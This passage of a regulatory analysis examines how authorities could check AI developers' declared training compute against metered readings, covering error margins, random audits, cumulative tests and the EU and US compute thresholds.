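| 1.2 | 1.24 (6%) | 1.13 (20%) |
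| 1.3 | 1.35 (2%) | 1.22 (8%) |
| 1.5 | 1.55 (0.1%) | 1.41 (0.7%) |

Deterring developers from understating their compute can take a much lower detection rate than the 95% used earlier for reliable detection. If a 40% detection rate is required, a margin of 1.55 would be enough to deter developers from using 1.5 times what they declare. But a single comparison could deter them from using 1.1 times what they declare only by flagging a large share of honest developers.

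### When a margin becomes an allowance

Developers could come to treat a published compute margin as part of the limit, just as drivers who know that the police ignore anything below 107 km/h may start treating 107 as the speed limit. With a margin of 1.26, a €10 million gain from understating compute and a €15 million fine, understatements of up to 1.22-fold would be profitable even if the Commission proved every case it flagged. If it proved only 60% of them, understatements of up to 1.34-fold would be profitable, which is more than the margin.

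A developer that knew the margin could under-report without outright lying, because it has to make judgements about utilisation, restarts and which work counts, and could choose the lowest defensible figure each time. The European Commission's 30% tolerance covers errors in either direction, and the guidelines do not require the reported figure to be the provider's central estimate. A provider that thought 9.0×10^24 FLOP was the most likely figure could report 7.0×10^24 and argue that it was within 30%.

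Honest developers might also adjust their figures to avoid an examination. By declaring 10% more compute than it used, a developer could reduce its chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1% at a margin of 1.26, though its declaration would be less accurate.

If many developers understated their compute, the authority could mistake the result for a meter error. For example, if they all declared 10% less than they used, the typical discrepancy ratio would be 1.11, and an authority that assumed most declarations were accurate might conclude that its meter read 11% high. Correcting the meter by that amount would make the understated declarations look accurate. An authority should therefore never calibrate its meter against the average of all declarations.

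### Three remedies

An authority could require a best estimate, a figure the developer considers as likely to be too high as too low. This adds almost no burden and makes clear that a tolerance for error does not permit developers to report the bottom of the range. An examiner could check whether the declared figure follows from the developer's documented assumptions. A higher total for the same work in the developer's own planning documents would be much better evidence of intent than a discrepancy ratio. However, examiners would normally see those documents only after a flag, and a single declaration rarely shows whether the developer's judgement is biased.

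Random deeper checks would lead inspectors to examine some declarations within the margin too. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, suggests random or routine audits of large data centres to catch developers that underreport compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds challenge inspections, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, for facilities that inspectors suspect of exceeding a compute threshold. These inspections would not help much with declarations that look normal, which would not raise suspicion.

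Suppose 95% of understatements that get a deeper check are caught and fined, and the authority applies this check to every flagged declaration and a random share of the rest. With a margin of 1.26 and a required P of 40%, it would have to check about 9% of the declarations that pass to deter 1.2-fold understatements, and about 31% to deter 1.1-fold ones. If developers file 100 declarations a year and each check takes half a staff-year, the lower rate would mean about nine extra checks and occupy four or five people, while the higher rate would mean about 29 and occupy about 15 people. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so the higher rate looks unrealistic.

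The authority could vary how often it checks, with more checks where a false declaration would be most profitable. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the auditor commits to an audit probability for each possible report, and in one version adjusts those probabilities to the overall pattern of reports. The authority should also keep some checks in reserve. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) finds that committing to a randomised schedule keeps the inspected party honest as long as inspections remain. If developers knew in October that the authority had no checks left for the year, the schedule would no longer deter them.

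The authority could instead keep the margin secret. Developers could not then aim just below it, and cautious ones would probably stay further below it. But a secret margin can also deter less, because a developer that wrongly believes it is wide may risk a larger gap. The margin might also not stay secret, because a company that files many declarations can gradually learn which ratios lead to questions. A newcomer cannot, so secrecy could favour the largest developers.

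Keeping the margin secret also raises objections about fairness and legal certainty. Developers need to know how accurate their records must be, and outsiders cannot easily check that an authority treats everyone alike if its rule is secret. One reply is that the margin only selects declarations for examination, while the legal duties stay the same and are public. Tax authorities often keep their methods of selecting returns for audit secret for similar reasons. This defence works only if a flag does nothing more than prompt questions.

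EU procedure might allow a secret margin. A provider facing a fine has a right to see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed, but not the Commission's internal documents. It is uncertain whether the courts would accept a secret margin in a dispute over a burdensome inspection.

Random checks combined with a best-estimate rule seem preferable to secrecy. The authority can publish its method, its accepted false-alarm rate and the share of declarations it will check at random, and keep secret only which ones it selects. Developers would then know the rule but not whether they would be checked, and the authority could show afterwards that it had done the promised number of checks.

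### Repeated small shortfalls

A developer might also understate every run by an amount too small to stand out. Suppose it declares 15% less compute than it used in each of five runs. The typical discrepancy ratio is 1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.18, and its logarithm x is 0.16. For one run, this is 1.15 standard deviations above zero, below the 1.64 needed for a flag at a 5% false-alarm rate. The authority would flag each run 31% of the time.

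If the errors are independent, testing the five runs separately would flag at least one of them 84% of the time, but it would also flag 23% of honest developers. Averaging x over the runs is better. The average is still 0.16, but its standard deviation falls to 0.141 ÷ √5, or 0.063. That puts the average 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the authority would flag it. This test detects the pattern 82% of the time and flags only 5% of honest developers.

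That calculation depends on the errors being independent. If the meter's whole 10% uncertainty is a shared calibration error, averaging reduces only the declaration and correction errors:

u² = 0.10² + (0.08² + 0.06²) ÷ 5 = 0.012.

The standard deviation of the average is then 0.11, so the result is only 1.5 standard deviations, which is not enough for a flag. More runs would hardly help, since even a hundred would raise the result only to 1.6.

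Calibrating the meter would help much more. If a joint test reduced the shared error to 3%, the five runs would be 3.0 standard deviations above zero. The authority could also compare the developer with others that use the same chips for similar work, because an error common to all of them would cancel out. The comparison would not work if the others were understating by the same amount.

The invented run, with a ratio of 1.23, passes on its own. But if the developer's next run also had a ratio of 1.23, their average would be 1.7 standard deviations above zero even if the meter error were fully shared between them, and the authority should ask about both runs.

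### Cumulative-sum tests

An authority that receives declarations one at a time can keep a running score for each developer instead of waiting for a fixed number of runs. After each run, it calculates

new score = old score + x − k,

and sets the score to zero if the result is negative. It flags the developer when the score exceeds a chosen limit. The allowance k is usually about half the average discrepancy that the authority wants to detect, so that honest declarations tend to bring the score back down.

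With k = 0.08 and a limit of 0.35, both illustrative, a developer that always declares 15% too little would add about 0.08 to its score per run and typically pass the limit at the fifth run. If the errors are independent, an honest developer would cause a false alarm about once in 90 runs. Resetting the score at zero prevents a long series of low ratios from offsetting later high ones. A shared meter error would also build up in the score, so this test needs a calibrated meter as much as the simple average does.

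Nuclear inspectors have a related test that adds up the material unaccounted for over several periods. Avenhaus and Zamir show that when early detection has no special value, the best test uses only this total, not how the loss is spread over time. When early detection matters, the inspector should also be prepared to raise an alarm after the first period. In their numerical examples, increasing the penalty for late detection lowered the threshold for an early alarm considerably but hardly changed the overall false-alarm and miss rates.

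The result applies only partly to training compute. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that the operator needs a fixed total amount of material and gains nothing from less. AI developers do not accumulate undeclared FLOP towards a fixed total, because the EU threshold applies to each model separately. A cumulative test can therefore reveal a habit of understating, but an examiner still has to establish what happened in each run.

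### Yearly balances for each developer

A yearly balance adds up all the computation on a developer's chips and compares it with the total the developer has accounted for, including training, research and serving users. It can reveal undeclared runs, which have no discrepancy ratio. It is also unaffected by disputes over which of two models a piece of work belongs to.

Cloud companies could supply part of the data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that they report each customer's total compute to the US government twice a year, after checking it against the hours they billed. It also recommends an information-sharing platform for cloud companies, since customers can split their work among several of them. An authority would need similar reports from developers that own their chips. Scher and Thiergart say that only verified uses should count towards the total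 accounted for. Otherwise, a developer could balance its accounts by overstating other work.

The balance should supplement the comparison of individual runs, because one very large run can hide discrepancies in several smaller ones. Suppose a developer accurately declares one run of 10^26 FLOP but understates four runs of 1.1×10^25 FLOP by 15% each. All four would appear to be below the EU threshold. The year's total would be only 1.05 times the declared total, while each of the four runs would typically measure 1.18 times its declared figure.

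Many developers will train too few large models in a year for a reliable average, so an authority should carry its records over from one year to the next. EU law leaves time for this because the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for repeated conduct that period starts only when the conduct stops. A request for information restarts the five years, though the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

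## Margins close to the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

A developer that declares 7.0×10^24 FLOP but used 1.43 times as much has crossed the EU's 10^25 threshold and must meet the obligations for models with systemic risk. If it had declared 2.0×10^24 FLOP and been off by the same factor, its true total would be 2.9×10^24 FLOP and its legal obligations would not change.

The table shows the smallest understatement that would hide a threshold crossing. The last column gives the chance that the 1.26 margin would flag an understatement of that size, given the combined uncertainty of 0.141.

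| Declared compute (FLOP) | Next threshold | Understatement that hides a crossing | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0×10^24 | 10^25 | 5.0-fold | Almost 100% |
| 7.0×10^24 | 10^25 | 1.43-fold | 81% |
| 9.5×10^24 | 10^25 | 1.05-fold | 10% |
| 3.0×10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3-fold | Almost 100% |
| 8.0×10^25 | 10^26 | 1.25-fold | 47% |

A single margin therefore works worst just below a threshold, where a small understatement is enough to avoid the duties. The model declared at 3.0×10^25 is already over the EU threshold, but its actual compute could still exceed 10^26.

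How close a run is to 10^26 also depends on whether US law counts repeated operations. If it does, a run with 7.5×10^25 model FLOP and full recomputation has reached the threshold.

### Which duties begin at each threshold

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties on each side of the 10^25 threshold, and *Article 55* of the Act contains most of those added above the threshold. The American column summarises the California and New York laws.

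| Training compute (FLOP) | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^25 | For general-purpose models: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | None based on compute |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | Also notification, model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | None based on compute |
| Above 10^26 | Nothing further | Transparency and incident reporting, plus safety frameworks for large developers |

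If a provider understated its compute and this hid that a model had crossed 10^26 FLOP, the crossing would add duties only under American law. The European Commission could still fine the provider for supplying incorrect information.

The EU duties apply from the moment a model crosses 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's guidelines, this holds even if the provider never notified anyone and the Commission discovers the crossing later. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence and comply with the duties while the Commission decides. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1×10^25 FLOP probably has a better case than one at 5×10^25.

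A model can also cross the threshold after release. The guidelines treat everything the provider does after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP should monitor its actual and expected compute throughout that lifecycle. The developer of the invented run can add 3.0×10^24 FLOP of further training before reaching the threshold if its declaration is right, but only 1.36×10^24 FLOP if the reconciled count of 8.64×10^24 FLOP is right.

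The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on local companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, a developer would have to understate the invented run's compute 14-fold to hide a crossing. An authority should therefore define "close" as a share of the current threshold, so that its rule still works if the threshold changes.

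### Whether a twofold error matters

Erben and colleagues argue that even a large error in measuring compute does little harm, because thresholds are a factor of ten apart. In their example, someone overestimates a run of 2×10^25 FLOP as 4×10^25, and it still falls between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion. They write that the exact details of how compute is measured "are not critical" because pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By comparison, a twofold error hardly affects how well compute indicates risk. Heim co-wrote both publications, so they are not independent.

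How long a developer could delay its EU duties by under-declaring compute depends on how fast its training compute grows. Compute doubles in six months if it grows fourfold a year, and in just over five months if it grows fivefold, the upper end of Erben and colleagues' range for 2018–2024. At these rates, a developer that always declared half its compute could delay its duties by five or six months. A 1.26-fold gap corresponds to about two months. These rates describe the period up to 2024, and if compute now only doubles each year, a twofold error would allow a delay of a full year.

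The argument is weaker for an individual developer near a threshold. Erben and colleagues chose a run that stays in the same class when its estimate doubles. A run of 1.4×10^25 FLOP declared at 7.0×10^24 has the same twofold error, but its developer avoids the systemic-risk duties and could do so for years if it kept building models of that size.

A model trained with between 10^25 and 2×10^25 FLOP would appear to be below the EU threshold of 10^25 if its developer declared half the true figure. If the true totals between 10^25 and 10^26 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, 30% of them would be in that range. The actual share may be higher, because smaller models are more common. Kumar and Manning forecast 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26 for the end of 2026, and a smooth curve through those forecasts puts about 23 models in the range.

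Developers may also cluster just below the threshold. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to push developers towards methods that need less compute, and they list under-reporting to avoid duties as one of their two main compliance concerns. One developer could end its training at 9.5×10^24 FLOP and declare that figure honestly, while another could train to 1.1×10^25 FLOP and declare 9.5×10^24. Nobody seems to have shown yet that AI developers cluster like this, but if they do, an authority will receive many declarations in the range where it is hardest to use its meter to tell honest declarations from false ones.

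Erben and colleagues seem right about where to set a threshold, because a model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 9.5×10^24. But enforcement has to treat developers alike, and a threshold that some can exceed by a factor of two without consequence is unfair to those that count their compute honestly. A narrow crossing justifies questions but seldom a confrontation, as with the slight breaches that the test-ban negotiators agreed to tolerate.

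### The chance that the invented run crossed 10^25

The meter alone can give a rough probability that a run crossed a threshold. The calculation leaves out the declaration and its error, so the uncertainty includes only the meter's 10% and the 6% for the corrections:

u = √(0.10² + 0.06²) = 0.117.

The invented run's reconciled count is 8.64×10^24 FLOP. To have reached 10^25, its true compute must be higher than the count by

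ln(10 ÷ 8.64) = 0.146,

which is 1.25 standard uncertainties. With normally distributed errors, the chance of this is about 10%.

This figure depends on the authority's prior, which is what it believed about the total before reading the meter. The prior used here treats all totals as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, so a true total between 7.0×10^24 and 7.7×10^24 is as likely as one between 1.0×10^25 and 1.1×10^25. It also takes no account of the developer's declaration. The table shows the result under other priors.

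| Belief before the meter reading | Chance that the run crossed 10^25 |
|---|---|
| All totals equally likely on a logarithmic scale, declaration ignored | 10% |
| Smaller models more common, as in Kumar and Manning's forecast, declaration ignored | 9% |
| A 10% chance that the developer used 1.1×10^25 FLOP, otherwise an honest declaration | 4.6% |
| A 2% chance that the developer used 1.1×10^25 FLOP, otherwise an honest declaration | 0.9% |
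| Certainly an honest declaration, with an uncertainty of 8% | Less than 0.001% |

The answer depends mostly on how far the authority trusts the developer. The first row seems the most sensible for deciding whom to question, because the authority is checking the declaration. But it should not describe the result as a 10% chance that the developer lied.

The 10% figure also depends on job records having confirmed full recomputation. If the developer used selective recomputation instead, the reconciled count would be 1.12×10^25 FLOP, and the chance that the training run crossed the 10^25 threshold would be about 84%.

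### Three rules on three runs

An authority could use a fixed margin of 30%, the margin of 1.26 based on the combined uncertainty, or a threshold rule. The threshold rule flags a run declared below a threshold if the meter reading implies more than a 5% chance that the run crossed it. The table applies all three to the invented run and two others, one much smaller and one much larger.

| | Smaller run | Invented run | Larger run |
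|---|---|---|---|
| Declared compute (FLOP) | 2.0×10^24 | 7.0×10^24 | 3.0×10^25 |
| Reconciled count (FLOP) | 3.6×10^24 | 8.64×10^24 | 4.5×10^25 |
| Discrepancy ratio | 1.80 | 1.23 | 1.50 |
| Next threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Chance of having crossed it | Practically zero | 10% | Practically zero |
| Fixed 30% margin | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Margin of 1.26 | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Threshold rule | Pass | Flag | Pass |

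The two margins, which test whether a declaration is accurate, flag the smaller and larger runs. The threshold rule flags only the invented run, because it tests whether a model might be in the wrong legal class.

The smaller run's declaration is almost certainly wrong, because with normal errors only about one accurate declaration in 60,000 would produce a ratio of 1.80. But the model would still be far below 10^25 FLOP even if the meter were right. The invented run has a much more ordinary ratio and almost the same unexplained excess (1.64×10^24 FLOP, compared with 1.6×10^24 for the smaller run), but its excess could affect which duties apply.

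At this uncertainty, the threshold rule means flagging every reconciled count above 83% of the threshold, or 8.3×10^24 FLOP for the EU. One can also justify that limit without a prior, because 95% of models with a true total of exactly 10^25 FLOP would have reconciled counts above it.

The threshold rule is much better at catching narrow crossings. If a developer used 1.05×10^25 FLOP and declared 9.5×10^24, the 1.26 margin would flag it only 17% of the time, while the threshold rule would flag it 98% of the time. But the threshold rule would also flag 8% of honest developers that actually used 7.0×10^24 FLOP, 39% at 8.0×10^24 and 77% at 9.0×10^24.

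This is tolerable if a flag leads to a few questions and few models are in that range. If the curve through Kumar and Manning's forecast is extended below 10^25, it gives about 8 models between 8.3×10^24 and 10^25 by the end of 2026, compared with 77 above the threshold. Clustering would increase the number just below the threshold, perhaps by a lot.

The larger run's excess is 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which is enough to train a second model above the EU threshold. The developer might have trained such a model on the same chips without declaring it, and the threshold rule would not catch this. An authority should therefore also check whether the unexplained compute would exceed a threshold by itself.

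### A precedent in emissions trading

EU law already sets a lower tolerance for reporting errors by larger emitters of carbon dioxide. Power stations, steelworks and other installations in the EU's emissions trading system report their yearly emissions, and an accredited verifier checks the reports. Under the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2018/2067, errors are material if together they exceed 5% of the reported emissions, or 2% for installations that emit more than 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

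The stricter percentage for larger plants keeps the error margin from growing in proportion to emissions. At a plant that emits 400,000 tonnes, 5% is 20,000 tonnes. At a plant that emits 5 million tonnes, 5% would be 250,000 tonnes, while 2% is 100,000.

Training compute carries no charge per FLOP, so an error in the declared total matters legally mainly when it puts the model on the wrong side of a threshold. Whether it does depends on how close the total is to the threshold as well as on the size of the error. Emitters, by contrast, have to surrender an allowance for every tonne, so an error of 100,000 tonnes is worth the same money whatever their total emissions.

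Under the emissions rules, a misstatement below 5% or 2% is still material if it could affect how the authority treats the report. The equivalent for compute would be a small discrepancy that could change a model's legal class.

The emissions rules' 5% and 2% margins would not work for compute meters yet. With a combined uncertainty of 0.141, a 5% margin would flag 36% of accurate declarations and a 2% margin would flag 44%. Those rules can be stricter partly because installations measure fuel with well-established methods, and the largest installations must meet the tightest accuracy requirements.

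### A graded schedule

An authority can base its response on both the margin and the threshold rule. In the schedule below, "threshold" means the next threshold above the declared figure. The limits of 83% and 1.26 are specific to the illustrative uncertainties.

| Reconciled count as a share of the threshold | Ratio up to 1.26 | Ratio above 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 83% | No action, apart from random checks | Ask for an explanation or a corrected figure |
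| 83% to 100% | Ask for the training configuration and the running compute total | Formal request for job records |
| Above 100% | Formal request for job records | Formal request, then an inspection if the records do not explain the gap |

If the unexplained compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the authority should make a formal request whatever the ratio.

The smaller run is at 36% of the threshold with a ratio of 1.80, so its developer would have to explain or correct its figure, perhaps in response to a letter with a generous deadline. The invented run is at 86% with a ratio of 1.23, so its developer would get a short set of questions, beginning with recomputation. Under the table, the larger run would lead only to a request for an explanation, but its excess of 1.5×10^25 FLOP justifies a formal request.

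With a better meter, fewer honest developers near a threshold would face questions. If a joint calibration cut the meter's uncertainty from 10% to 3% and left the hypothetical run's reading unchanged, the chance that the run crossed the threshold would fall from 10% to 1.5%. The first limit would rise from 83% to 90% of the threshold, so the threshold rule would no longer flag the run. But the margin would fall from 1.26 to 1.19, and the run's ratio of metered to declared compute is 1.23, so the developer would still have to explain or correct its figure. If the calibration instead showed that the meter read 10% low, the corrected count would be 9.6×10^24 FLOP, with a 27% chance that the run crossed the threshold. The ratio would then be 1.37, high enough for a formal request even under the original margin.

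An imprecise meter makes the schedule hard to use near a threshold. If the uncertainty of the reconciled count were 0.30, the first limit would fall to 61% of the threshold. At the 10^25 threshold, the authority would then have to question developers whose models were metered at only 6.1×10^24 FLOP.

The EU's existing powers fit most of these steps, and Lawfare describes them as designed to escalate in sequence. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office may start with a structured dialogue, which would suit the short questions. The Commission can then formally request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. Stan notes that refusal alone can lead to a fine.

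The last step has a weaker legal basis. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the requested information is insufficient, but the Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Training code could show whether the developer used full recomputation, but not how long the chips ran. The article also allows "further appropriate technical means", but it is unclear whether these include reading chip counters or repeating part of a training run, so for now an inspector would probably need the developer's consent to do either.
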